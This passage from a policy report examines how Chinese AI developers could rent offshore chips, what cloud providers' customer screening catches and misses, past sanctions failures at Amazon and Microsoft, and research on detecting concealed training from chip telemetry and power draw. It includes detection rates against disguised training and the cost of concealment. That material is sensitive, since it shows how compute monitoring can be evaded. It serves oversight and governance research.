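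Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. That is a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and roughly a thousandth of that used for Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs like this one had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but doubted that they would catch up this decade. It considered getting enough chips a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

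That is much less of an obstacle for Alibaba or ByteDance, which can pay for tens of thousands of chips at each of three sites, than for a network of volunteers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a worked example of a 10-gigawatt training run, far larger than any to date, spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects developers to build much larger single data centers first, because they are simpler and more efficient.

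The same reasoning probably explains why there is no documented case of a Chinese company combining rented and private machines in one training run. As long as these companies could lease a large cluster in Johor, they had little reason to accept the extra engineering and the loss of efficiency. A company might also have done it without disclosing it, since developers often publish a model's design and scores without saying where they trained it.

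### Different stages in different places

Running different stages at different sites is much easier than splitting one stage across them, because the sites don't have to stay synchronised. Developers first collect and clean text, then pretrain the model to predict it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good answers. Finally, developers serve the finished model, which means running it for users.

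| Stage | Machines needed | What moves between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Mostly ordinary processors, plus AI chips if a model filters or writes text | Roughly 60 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens, once |
| Pretraining | Thousands of closely linked AI chips | Finished weights, once |
| Reinforcement learning | A linked cluster to update the model and separate servers to generate answers | New weights one way and text the other, repeatedly |
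| Serving | Many separate servers, preferably near users | Weights for each new version, then users' requests and the answers |

At 10 gigabits a second, sending 60 terabytes takes about 13 hours. Sending the 140 gigabytes of weights for a 70-billion-parameter model still takes 112 seconds, which hardly matters if the developer sends them once instead of every four seconds. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives divided the work this way.

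Pretraining needs a single large cluster more than any other stage, so it is the natural stage to run on rented chips abroad. Reinforcement learning depends less on one. The model writes many answers to each problem, software scores them, and a training cluster then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The servers that write the answers do not need to exchange data with each other, and they can use a version of the model that is two to five training steps old.

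Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from an Alibaba model with public weights, using answers generated on many separate machines. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines or groups of machines contributed answers, and generating them took four times as much computing as training on them. So about 80% of the computing could be done in scattered places with ordinary connections. A company's older private machines might be quite useful for generating answers, as long as they have enough memory to hold the model.

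Limited evidence suggests that Chinese companies carry out different stages of work on a model at different sites. The Irish Times reports that, in addition to the offshore training already described, Chinese companies use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside China. But the article describes the industry as a whole and does not trace a particular model from one site to the next.

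Moonshot's search for chips in Europe fits the same pattern. The company mainly wanted them to serve users but also asked about training capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which relays a CNBC report. These were talks, and no contract has become public.

### Chinese limits on exporting data

Chinese law affects which stages can move abroad, but it is less strict than the ban on exporting private data that The Irish Times describes. The main laws, on data security and personal information, date from 2021, and regulators relaxed the procedures for exporting data in March 2024.

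A company must now pass a government security assessment before it exports the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, about 10,000 or more. For smaller amounts, a standard contract or a certificate is often enough, and exports of non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people generally need neither. Exporting any amount of "important data", meaning information that bears on national security or the economy, requires an assessment. Letting someone abroad read data stored in China also counts as an export.

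These limits have little effect on most pretraining text, which comes from public websites. A subsidiary can collect much of it outside China. Web text does contain personal information, and it is unclear how strictly regulators would treat a large collection of it. The limits matter much more when a bank or hospital in China wants a model trained on its own records. Approval might be possible, but it takes time and the client may not want to ask for it. It is usually simpler to bring the weights into China and finish the training there, on private machines or a Chinese cloud.

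A training run split between private machines in China and rented chips abroad could in theory avoid moving personal records out of the country. In DiLoCo, each site trains on its own share of the data and sends only changes to the model's parameters, so the records could stay at the Chinese site. But researchers have reconstructed training examples from such updates in some settings, and a finished model can sometimes repeat text from its training data, so a cautious lawyer would not assume that an update contains no personal information. There is no documented case of a Chinese developer relying on the argument that the records stay in place for a run that included rented chips abroad.

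### What each provider sees

A cloud provider always knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the most training the customer could have done on them. If a subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s for 96 days, the chips can perform no more than about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, even at full theoretical speed. The provider also sees how much data enters and leaves, but not normally what the data contains. It may not be able to tell training from other heavy work.

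The ceiling covers only the provider's own machines. In a joint run, each provider sees a cluster that is busy for weeks and exchanges data with an outside address. It cannot see how many chips are at the other end or who owns them. The provider might notice the regular exchanges, but backing up files to another site or running a large database in two places also produces regular traffic. No cloud provider has any record of the work done on private machines.

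When a company runs the stages of a model's development in different places, the provider that hosts pretraining sees the most. It sees a very large amount of text come in, thousands of chips run for months, and a file the size of a model go out, but it may not learn what happens to the model afterward. A provider that only serves the finished model sees the weights arrive, followed by user requests. It may not know where the model was trained or whether the customer was involved in training it.

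*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing these methods, notes that large data centers have been attractive targets for controls because they are easy to detect and a few companies own them. Spreading a run over several sites weakens both advantages. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules that depend on finding large data centers cannot reach models that developers can train without one, which for now are small. To measure a larger run split across several providers, a regulator would have to combine their records, which is presumably why the 2026 remote access rule has a provision on linked data centers.

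Using more providers gives a company only limited extra secrecy. Every cloud account needs a customer name, a means of payment and usually some explanation of what the chips are for. A subsidiary that rents from three providers has to pass three sets of checks, and each provider then holds part of the record.

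## What checks at sign-up catch and miss

A Singapore or Malaysia subsidiary that wants to rent chips from AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud first has to open an account and show that it can pay. The provider compares the subsidiary's name with government lists and checks which country it is in. If the order is large, staff also look at its finances and may ask who owns it and what the chips are for.

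Cloud providers built most of these checks to stop fraud, unpaid bills and breaches of sanctions. Before November 2026, providers had little legal reason to look for Chinese ownership, so a subsidiary could pass every check without hiding its parent. All three providers publish contract terms that show what a customer promises and when they may refuse service, but they say little about their internal procedures, and the terms don't show how thoroughly they check customers.

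### Account and payment details

AWS requires a valid email address and form of payment for every account. Anyone who signs up on behalf of a company declares that they have authority to bind it to the contract, which takes effect when they click to accept. Customers promise AWS that the details they give at registration are accurate, complete and not misleading.

Charging a card mainly catches stolen cards and reveals little about who owns the subsidiary. The subsidiary's bank probably knows much more, because anti-money-laundering laws in Singapore and Malaysia require banks to identify the people who own or control a business customer. Those laws do not generally cover cloud providers, and banks do not share their ownership records with the businesses their customers pay, including cloud providers.

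Tax details can be more useful. AWS can ask for any information it needs to work out whether to charge local sales tax, and a tax registration number connects the account to a company on the public register. If a Chinese parent holds the shares directly, the provider could find the parent's name in the register. AWS, Microsoft and Google have not said whether they routinely check.

Cloud providers must collect tax by law, but most other account checks are voluntary. In 2024, BIS proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers, which suggests that they had no general duty to do so at the time.

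Account details can also go out of date. AWS allows one company to transfer an account to another if they meet its published requirements. A new owner can buy the subsidiary itself, and the customer's name, card and tax number may all stay the same.

### Names on government lists

Screening software puts names into a standard form, for example by removing "Pte. Ltd." and punctuation. It then scores how closely a customer's name resembles each name on the lists, and sends any match that scores above a threshold to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more misspellings but also flags more innocent customers.

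American law forbids most dealings with people and companies that the Treasury has blocked, whose names are on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the list and can penalise even an honest mistake. The law does not require screening or prescribe a method, but a global company could hardly comply without screening customers in some way.

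The Entity List restricts exports, so before November 2026 it did not generally stop a provider from renting chips to a company on it. AWS's contract is stricter and requires each customer to warrant that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a list of restricted parties, such as the Entity List.

Zhipu's listing probably does not currently cover its Singapore unit, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology, but if the unit applied for an AWS account, it could not truthfully give the warranty. A name check would probably miss the problem, because "Jingsheng Hengxing" looks nothing like "Zhipu" or "Z.ai". AWS would need to research the unit's owner or rely on the customer to be honest.

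Screening also finds only companies that a government has already identified. Until late November 2026, an accurate search for Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions on the Entity List would have found nothing. A search should now find it, but may also flag some of the many unrelated businesses called Apex.

### Countries

The United States forbids nearly all trade with a few places, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Providers can check a customer's billing address, the country where its card was issued and the location of its IP address against a list of these places. As with blocked companies, the law forbids the business, but providers must work out for themselves how to avoid it.

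A reply to hirohitosue in *Could you tell me that the server location of GCP services?* quotes Google documentation that restricts some business services in places such as Crimea and Cuba. China is not under a general trade embargo of this kind, so a Chinese billing address would not ordinarily rule a customer out, and a Singapore address would be even less likely to.

Google treats China differently when it ships hardware. Google Cloud's *GDC air-gapped Appliance Restricted Destination List* covers a machine that runs Google's cloud software without an internet connection. As of May 2025, the list included China and Hong Kong among the places where Google restricts shipments it hasn't approved in writing. Google based the list on the license requirements for advanced chips and equipment containing them. Google would have to consider those requirements before sending such a machine to Shenzhen,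 but at that time it generally didn't have to consider them before letting a Shenzhen company's subsidiary log in to one in Singapore.

### Credit and sales reviews

Renting 1,000 H100s cost about $143,000 a day at AWS's October block price in the United States. Few companies could charge that to a credit card for long, and few providers would have so many linked chips idle, so a customer that wants a large cluster usually has to speak to someone at the provider.

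AWS customers who ask for higher usage limits must give accurate information in the request. Google Cloud must approve each request to reserve machines for a future date, though it agrees not to refuse or delay unreasonably. Staff can ask about the customer when they review these requests, but the reviews are commercial checks that the law does not require. Reviewers mainly want to know whether the customer will pay and whether the machines will be available.

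Since October 2025, Google Cloud's terms have allowed it to revise or revoke credit it has already extended. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Export Control Laws must not be breached* that the terms changed again in September 2026. Google may now immediately suspend a customer that uses a delayed payment method if it reasonably sees a risk of non-payment, even if no payment is late.

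A credit review can reveal a customer's owner by accident. A new subsidiary has little money and no trading history, so the provider may ask for its parent's accounts or a parent guarantee. The provider has less reason to ask when the customer pays in advance, as AWS requires for block rental.

A salesperson may well know more about a customer than automated sign-up checks detect. A large technology company usually introduces itself, explains what it wants to build and negotiates a discount. Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, and they almost certainly knew that their customers were Chinese. But their job was to sell to those customers, so this knowledge did not serve as a warning.

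### Questions about ownership and end use

Google's terms forbid customers to use its services in a way that breaches export control laws. A general Microsoft clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, requires customers to obey restrictions on destinations, end users and end use. GMI Cloud is a smaller company that rents out AI chips. The warranty in its *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* also covers the customer's affiliates, subcontractors and end users.

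Clauses like these detect nothing by themselves. They may discourage a dishonest customer, and they give the provider grounds to close the account if it later learns that the customer lied. But a Singapore subsidiary with an unlisted Chinese parent could honestly accept the AWS warranty and the Google and Microsoft clauses, because none of them covers where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

In a real ownership check, the cloud provider would ask for documents showing the chain of shareholders up to the top company, and find out where that company's executives work. In an end-use check, it would ask what the customer plans to run, for whom, and who will receive the results. Microsoft did something similar in Russia before it stopped new sales there in March 2022. Its "High Risk Deal Desk" had to clear Russian service contracts. According to OFAC (2023), the process included a detailed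 review of the ultimate end customer and the deal's structure, to identify who would benefit from the service.

So at least one of the three US cloud companies knew how to ask these questions. OFAC describes the desk only in connection with Russia, and Microsoft has not said whether it reviewed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in a similar way. It would have had less reason to, since serving most of them was legal.

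The law made some ownership research necessary in practice, because the Treasury's fifty percent test covers companies that are on no list. Providers also could not ignore signs of weapons or military-intelligence use. Otherwise, asking about ownership and end use was voluntary until the 2026 remote access rule introduced due diligence on data center customers.

### What Amazon missed

In July 2020 Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to settle apparent violations of several American sanctions programmes. Over about seven years to October 2018, its websites had accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, staff at the embassies of sanctioned countries, and people on the SDN list. The transactions totalled about $269,000 and were mostly for cheap retail goods, according to OFAC (2020).

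Some of the failures involved spelling. Amazon's software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea and "Krimea" is a common variation. A list of cities and alternative spellings would have caught it. In several hundred cases, the software missed even correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the SDN list. OFAC attributed the problems mainly to screening that did not analyse all the relevant customer and transaction data, which better name matching alone would not fix.

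Amazon also failed to stop orders to Iranian embassies in other countries, including orders for personal security products from people at the embassies in Tokyo and Brussels. A check on the destination country would not have flagged these orders, even when the address included the words "Embassy of Iran", because neither Japan nor Belgium is under sanctions. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore presents the same difficulty, because it is located in one country and affiliated with a company in another.

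This is only indirect evidence about AWS, because OFAC described retail orders and did not mention the cloud business, which may have used different software. Amazon handles billions of transactions a year, and OFAC did not publish how many listed people Amazon correctly stopped, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the several hundred misses.

The maximum penalty was just over $1 billion. OFAC settled for half the value of the transactions because Amazon had reported itself and the case was not "egregious", the term for the most serious violations. Amazon promised better screening, more compliance staff and regular updates to its record of which internet addresses belong to sanctioned places.

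### What Microsoft missed

Microsoft's case is larger and more relevant to cloud rental. In April 2023 it agreed to pay OFAC about $2.98 million for 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019. All but 87 fell under the Russia and Ukraine sanctions. Microsoft had supplied about $12.1 million of software and related services to prohibited customers, including more than 100 blocked parties.

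The case concerned software licenses, mostly sold through distributors and resellers, and not the rental of servers on Azure. But the customers activated and managed the software partly through Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft continued to provide a service after the sale. OFAC describes several weaknesses in its checks:

- In some sales programmes, resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the final customer, and Microsoft did not get it elsewhere.
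- The screening compared customers with names on the SDN list, but missed unlisted companies that SDNs owned by 50% or more.
- It missed blocked parties' Cyrillic and Chinese names, even though many customers in Russia and China gave their details in their own scripts.
- Microsoft held names, addresses and tax numbers in different databases and did not combine them to find a match.
- It did not always check existing customers promptly when the government added new names to the list.

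In Russia, the reseller and the final customer agreed on the price between themselves. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller, and the reseller billed the customer. Payment details would therefore have identified a respectable reseller but not the customer who received the software.

Better software would not have prevented every violation, because employees can get around a check that works. After OFAC blocked Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas company, Microsoft's screening correctly rejected one of that company's subsidiaries. Employees of Microsoft Russia then arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

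BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes seven related incidents in 2016 and 2017. Employees of Microsoft Russia ordered licenses for a Russian construction agency that had worked on the Kerch Bridge between Russia and Crimea. The agency was on the Entity List, but the employees placed the orders in the names of parties that were not. United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Russian navy, was also on the list, and Microsoft added licenses for it under agreements with affiliates that were not on the list.

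The shipbuilding case is the closest to offshore chip rental, because a listed organisation got access through an unlisted affiliate's existing agreement. A check at sign-up could have been accurate about the affiliate and still missed who would use the software. BIS fined Microsoft $624,013 but credited it $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement, so Microsoft paid the two agencies about $3.3 million in total.

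Microsoft discovered the violations when it decided to review its past business. It then examined thousands of old transactions, researched ownership and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read correspondence. Much of the evidence was already in its own files. A review like this can find what automatic screening misses, but no provider could afford one for every new account.

Microsoft later began screening its data continuously instead of only at each transaction, and set up a team of investigators who together work in 16 foreign languages, including Chinese. These changes address several of the faults, but neither Microsoft nor OFAC has published figures on how well they work.

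Both companies found their own violations and reported them, so we can learn little from the settlements about companies that never looked for violations. The violations also ended in 2018 and 2019. The settlements are good evidence of how screening can fail, but not of how often AWS or Azure misses a customer today.

False customer names are still a problem. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had used another name for the university. This case did not involve cloud rental either, since Cadence sold controlled hardware, software and technology, but local staff again had information that the screening system lacked.

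### Five customers

Suppose five companies ask to rent 1,000 H100s from a US cloud provider in July 2026. None has an owner or client on a government list, and nothing suggests the chips would be used for weapons or military intelligence. On the usual reading of the rules at the time, the provider could serve all five without a license.

| Customer | What basic checks show | What could reveal the Chinese connection |
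|---|---|---|
| Openly owned Chinese subsidiary | A genuine Singapore company | Its register profile, accounts or own sales pitch |
| Unit with undisclosed owners | A genuine Malaysian company | Truthful ownership documents |
| Reseller's client | The reseller, and sometimes the client | The reseller's records |
| Minority-owned start-up | A genuine Singapore company | Its list of shareholders |
| Independent firm with a Chinese client | A genuine Malaysian company | A truthful answer about whom the work is for |

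The openly owned subsidiary uses its Shenzhen parent's name, and the parent holds all its shares directly. The subsidiary's managers tell the provider that they want to train a language model for the group. The company passes the name and country checks because it has nothing that they would flag, and the sales team knows who the customer is. In a real case of this kind, Google knowingly sells AI services, though not necessarily chip rental, to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

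Better screening would have made no difference in this case, because the provider could identify the customer and could lawfully serve it. Large Chinese companies with no listed parent had little reason to conceal a rental, at least from the provider. Such rentals reflect a gap in the law rather than a failure of know-your-customer checks, because no rule yet prohibited them.

The unit with undisclosed owners is much harder to check. Its only shareholder is a Cayman company whose owners the provider cannot look up. If the provider asks, it may get a truthful answer, a refusal or a lie. A refusal is useful because the provider can turn down the order. A lie may be very difficult to disprove, since the provider can't see the registers of beneficial owners either. Secrecy alone doesn't prove much, because investors often have ordinary reasons for privacy. But before November 2026 an unlisted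 Chinese parent gained little by hiding from the provider, so a customer that refused to name its owner deserved more suspicion than one that openly named a company in Shenzhen.

Whether sign-up checks cover a reseller's client depends on the contract. Under one Google Cloud arrangement, the client orders through a reseller, which sets the price and collects the money. The client also has its own agreement with Google, so Google has a name to screen. In July 2026 Google clarified how it deals with possible abuse by "non-TOS customers", according to Google Cloud's change log. These are apparently reseller clients who have not accepted Google's terms of service, and Google may know less about them.

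AWS's standard agreement bars customers from reselling its services, though AWS has separate arrangements with authorised resellers. An ordinary customer can still build a service on AWS and let others use it. AWS holds that customer responsible for its end users and normally doesn't deal with them directly, so the customer could supply computing to a Chinese company whose name AWS never receives. Reuters found that the four Chinese buyers that named AWS in their tenders all went through intermediaries, but this does not show that AWS was unaware of them. Even when a reseller doesn't name its clients, a provider can infer that they are probably Chinese if the reseller operates only in China.

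The minority-owned start-up has Singaporean founders who run it from Singapore and own 70% of it. A Chinese technology company owns the other 30%. A provider that flagged every Chinese shareholder would catch this start-up, but the alarm would usually be false, because the founders control the company and its headquarters is in Singapore.

That view could change if the investor were on the Entity List, because the start-up might then be unable to give AWS's warranty, which covers any party that "owns or controls" the customer. AWS does not say there whether a 30% shareholder counts. The view could also change if the investor had negotiated a right to use the start-up's rented chips, which could make it an end user. That right would be in a commercial contract, not in the list of shareholders.

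Malaysians own all of the independent firm, its office is in Kuala Lumpur and its documents are accurate. But a Shenzhen company has hired it to train a model and will receive the finished weights. Researching the firm's owners would not reveal this. The provider has to ask who the work is for, and the firm may consider its client's name confidential.

The size of an order may help identify a customer that is buying for someone else. If a consultancy with 20 employees asks for 1,000 chips, a sensible salesperson will wonder who is paying for them. Aolani's outsized chip order for ByteDance would prompt the same question. But a start-up that has just raised money can also place an order out of proportion to its past business, so a large order is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the customer is buying for another company.

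### How many alarms are correct

A provider could respond by flagging every account that might have an undeclared Chinese owner. Even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag customers without one, because undeclared affiliates are probably a small minority. The following figures are invented, since no provider publishes real ones.

Suppose a provider has 20,000 business accounts, and 100 belong to undeclared affiliates of Chinese companies. Its test catches 80% of the affiliates and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

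100 × 0.80 = 80 correct alarms

19,900 × 0.02 = 398 false alarms

80 ÷ (80 + 398) ≈ 17%

About one alarm in six is correct, and the test misses 20 affiliates. If each alarm takes three hours to investigate, the provider needs about 1,430 hours to investigate them all, which is most of a working year for one employee. It also has to question 398 companies that have done nothing wrong, and some of them may switch to another provider.

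The share of correct alarms is low mainly because few accounts belong to undeclared affiliates. If half of them did, about 98% of the same test's alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would also raise the share, to roughly 45%, with about 100 false alarms remaining.

The provider could add a second check by asking all 478 flagged customers for ownership documents. If this check confirmed 90% of the real affiliates and wrongly identified 5% of the others as affiliates, the provider would have 72 correct findings and about 20 wrong ones, so 78% would be right. But it would miss 28 affiliates instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful because a customer that lied convincingly at registration may have equally convincing documents.

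Large orders are a better place to start. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 accounts are for more than 500 chips each, and 40 of these belong to undeclared affiliates. The original test would produce 32 correct alarms and about seven false ones, so 82% of the alarms would be correct. With only 39 alarms, the provider could investigate each one properly. It would ignore the 60 affiliates with smaller accounts, but if they rent only a few chips each, they matter much less for training large models.

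Even if a check correctly flagged a customer, the provider would still have had to decide what to do. Before November 2026, the provider might have spent weeks establishing that the customer had a Chinese parent, then found that renting the chips to that customer was legal anyway.

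## What a provider can see after the account is open

A cloud provider has to measure its customers' usage to bill them, and it monitors its machines for faults and overheating. Once a Singapore or Malaysia subsidiary starts work, these records give the provider evidence that doesn't depend on what the subsidiary said at sign-up. The provider can learn a good deal from them about the work running on the chips, but much less about who ordered it.

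### Signals that need no access to customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers generally record, based on privacy policies, public documents and interviews with six providers. The table draws on that list and adds billing changes and support requests, which providers also routinely record.

| Signal | What it suggests about the work | What it suggests about the customer |
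|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they are linked | Thousands of closely linked chips suggest large-scale training | Possibly a richer backer than its accounts show |
| Hours in use | Weeks without a break suggest one long job | Very little |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, regular exchanges suggest one job across many machines | Very little |
| Traffic in and out | Little outside traffic fits training; constant small requests fit serving users | Where large files come from and go |
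| Power draw and chip activity | Steady, heavy use fits training | Nothing |
| Login addresses, times and device languages | Very little | Where the engineers probably are |
| Payments and billing changes | A sudden increase may mark the start of a large run | A new payer may be a parent or a client |
| Support requests | Questions about linking machines suggest training | Engineers' names, languages and working hours |

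Customers can hardly falsify how many chips they use or for how long, because the provider sets up the machines itself. They can partly disguise power use and network traffic, though doing so usually makes their work less efficient. Login details are much easier to falsify. The most reliable signals reveal the least about who the customer is.

If an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to a Singapore company's account every morning, the company may be a Hangzhou developer's subsidiary, but it could also be a Singaporean start-up with a remote employee or a Chinese contractor. A Chinese-owned subsidiary whose engineers all work in Singapore would produce no logins from China. Payments are also ambiguous, because a client or lender may pay the company's bill without owning any of its shares.

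Server logs don't show who owns the customer's shares or where its ultimate parent company is run, which are the facts needed to establish ownership and apply the headquarters test. A combination of signals can still give the provider a good reason to ask for ownership documents, especially if the customer has said it has no connection with China.

Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, though doing so would answer many questions about the work. Some also sell confidential computing, which uses protected areas of the chip to block the provider's access. On a bare metal machine, the customer runs all the software, so the provider may get fewer readings from inside the server, but it still controls the network.

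If a provider has readings from the chips, it can set a tighter upper limit on how much training a customer did than it could from rental hours alone. For example, if 1,000 rented H100s were idle half the time, the customer could have done at most half the training possible in those rental hours.

### Telling training from other work

Besides training AI models, customers use AI chips to answer users' questions with trained models (called serving), render video and run scientific simulations. The difference between training and serving mattered to providers after May 2025, when BIS issued a warning about Chinese customers that covered training but not serving.

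In older research that Heim and colleagues summarise, classifiers recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' work would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

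In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) study a situation closer to a cloud provider's. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (running a finished model), and 185 were other work, including simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

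Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, distinguished training from all other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It was also over 99% accurate on ordinary jobs run on GPU models left out of its training data. It works partly because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, since training also requires calculating how to change the model's parameters.

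The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. It classified 30 seconds of readings at a time, so at that rate a server that only answered user requests could trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A provider would have to look for a sustained pattern before questioning a customer.

Other researchers have measured chips from outside to avoid relying on readings that software could alter. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters.

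Measuring a whole building's power use might be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of power readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. But the readings were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

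*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. The H200 result is compatible with this conclusion because a fast probe on one chip records far more detail than an ordinary meter on a building. A provider can also combine power readings with network traffic and the customer's order.

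*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises against relying on the format of the numbers a chip processes to tell training from inference. Developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs longer, more precise numbers than inference.

### When the customer does not cooperate

Rahman and Tajdari also included 421 runs in which they tried to disguise training as something else. The classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average against types of disguise it had not seen. The average fell to 92.2% when they included attempts by someone who had studied the classifier, and accuracy was 43% to 87% in the hardest cases.

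Training on several chips at once was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging because training large models takes thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the test had only eight chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern with their external probe. After they prepared the classifier for other disguises, it caught at least 99% of training disguised by three of the four methods they tried, but only 48% to 88% of training disguised by the fourth. Adding a test for the parameter update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. All four methods slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

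In the simulated building, the most effective concealment hid training from up to 73% of five-minute checks. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues still detected at least 87% of these training runs. In small-scale experiments, this concealment raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. Concealing a run that would normally cost $10 million would therefore add about $9 million to $27 million, so a customer might prefer a provider that doesn't check for training.

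A provider can ask the customer to declare its work and then check for anything else, rather than try to recognise every kind of hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 GPU and built a model of the declared work alone. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

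The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm nearly the whole time the chip was idle, which a provider would quickly notice. But if the recordings included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, so the provider would have no warning that the monitor had failed.

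None of these studies tested thousands of chips in a working cloud with real customers. Unlike many of the observers these researchers had in mind, a provider owns the machines and can trust its own meters. But a regional cloud operator that gets most of its income from one Chinese developer would have little commercial incentive to investigate that developer, and a government that distrusted the operator would need independent measurements.

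### Work spread over several providers

If a subsidiary rents from AWS, Google Cloud and a Malaysian operator, each provider can measure only the work on its own chips. A single provider can fairly easily connect jobs across its own data centers if it knows that the accounts belong together. For checking compliance with an international agreement, Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that one actor may be coordinating many apparently separate customers.

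Connecting accounts at different cloud providers is harder. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a training run split across providers as difficult to recognise from its external network traffic unless the providers share information. If they compared records, they might find that the accounts had the same payer, or see traffic between their clusters at matching times.

A customer can also start a run with one provider and continue it with another. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it computes in total. A company that rents 50,000 linked chips for three weeks deserves attention even if it leaves before its total reaches a reporting threshold.

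They doubt that splitting a training run among providers would help much against a high threshold, because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the model needs 10²⁷. To stay below the threshold at each provider, the developer would need at least eleven of them. Each would have to supply nearly 30,000 H100s for 90 days, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, and few companies could supply even one such cluster.

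This reasoning doesn't apply to smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could train a similar model at one provider without reaching the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs but also make splitting easier.

### A know-your-customer scheme for computing

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require compute providers to run customer checks similar to those banks carry out. The checks would apply only above a threshold of total computing, initially about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, and expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models at first. The government would review the threshold as training methods and risks changed.

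The provider would have four main duties:

1. It would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations.
2. Before a customer reached the threshold, it would verify the company, its key personnel and its beneficial owners, and ask what the computing was for. Beneficial owners would include anyone with at least 25% of the company or substantial control over it.
3. It would look for usage that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it was only serving users.
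4. It would keep records and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

Possible signs of high risk included being on the Entity List, unclear funding, and owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern. The provider could also consider login addresses and large data transfers to or from such a country. A subsidiary openly owned by a Chinese company and above the threshold would probably have matched the high-risk profile, but a report would not automatically have ended its rental.

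Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access. They argued that a provider can shut off a cloud account at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. Renting also gives the United States some idea of what Chinese companies are doing, while a ban could push them towards foreign clouds or Chinese chips. They suggested requiring a license only when a company on the Entity List wants computing above a threshold.

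The argument is persuasive if providers monitor use and cut off customers when risks appear. Otherwise, a Chinese developer can finish its training run and download the model before anyone intervenes, and closing the account later would not recover the trained weights.

US banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers responded with more evasion, including splitting large cash transactions into smaller ones. Egan and Heim recommended that cloud providers share information to detect similar splitting by cloud customers. Antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so they asked the government to publish guidance on what it would allow.

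### The proposed rule of January 2024

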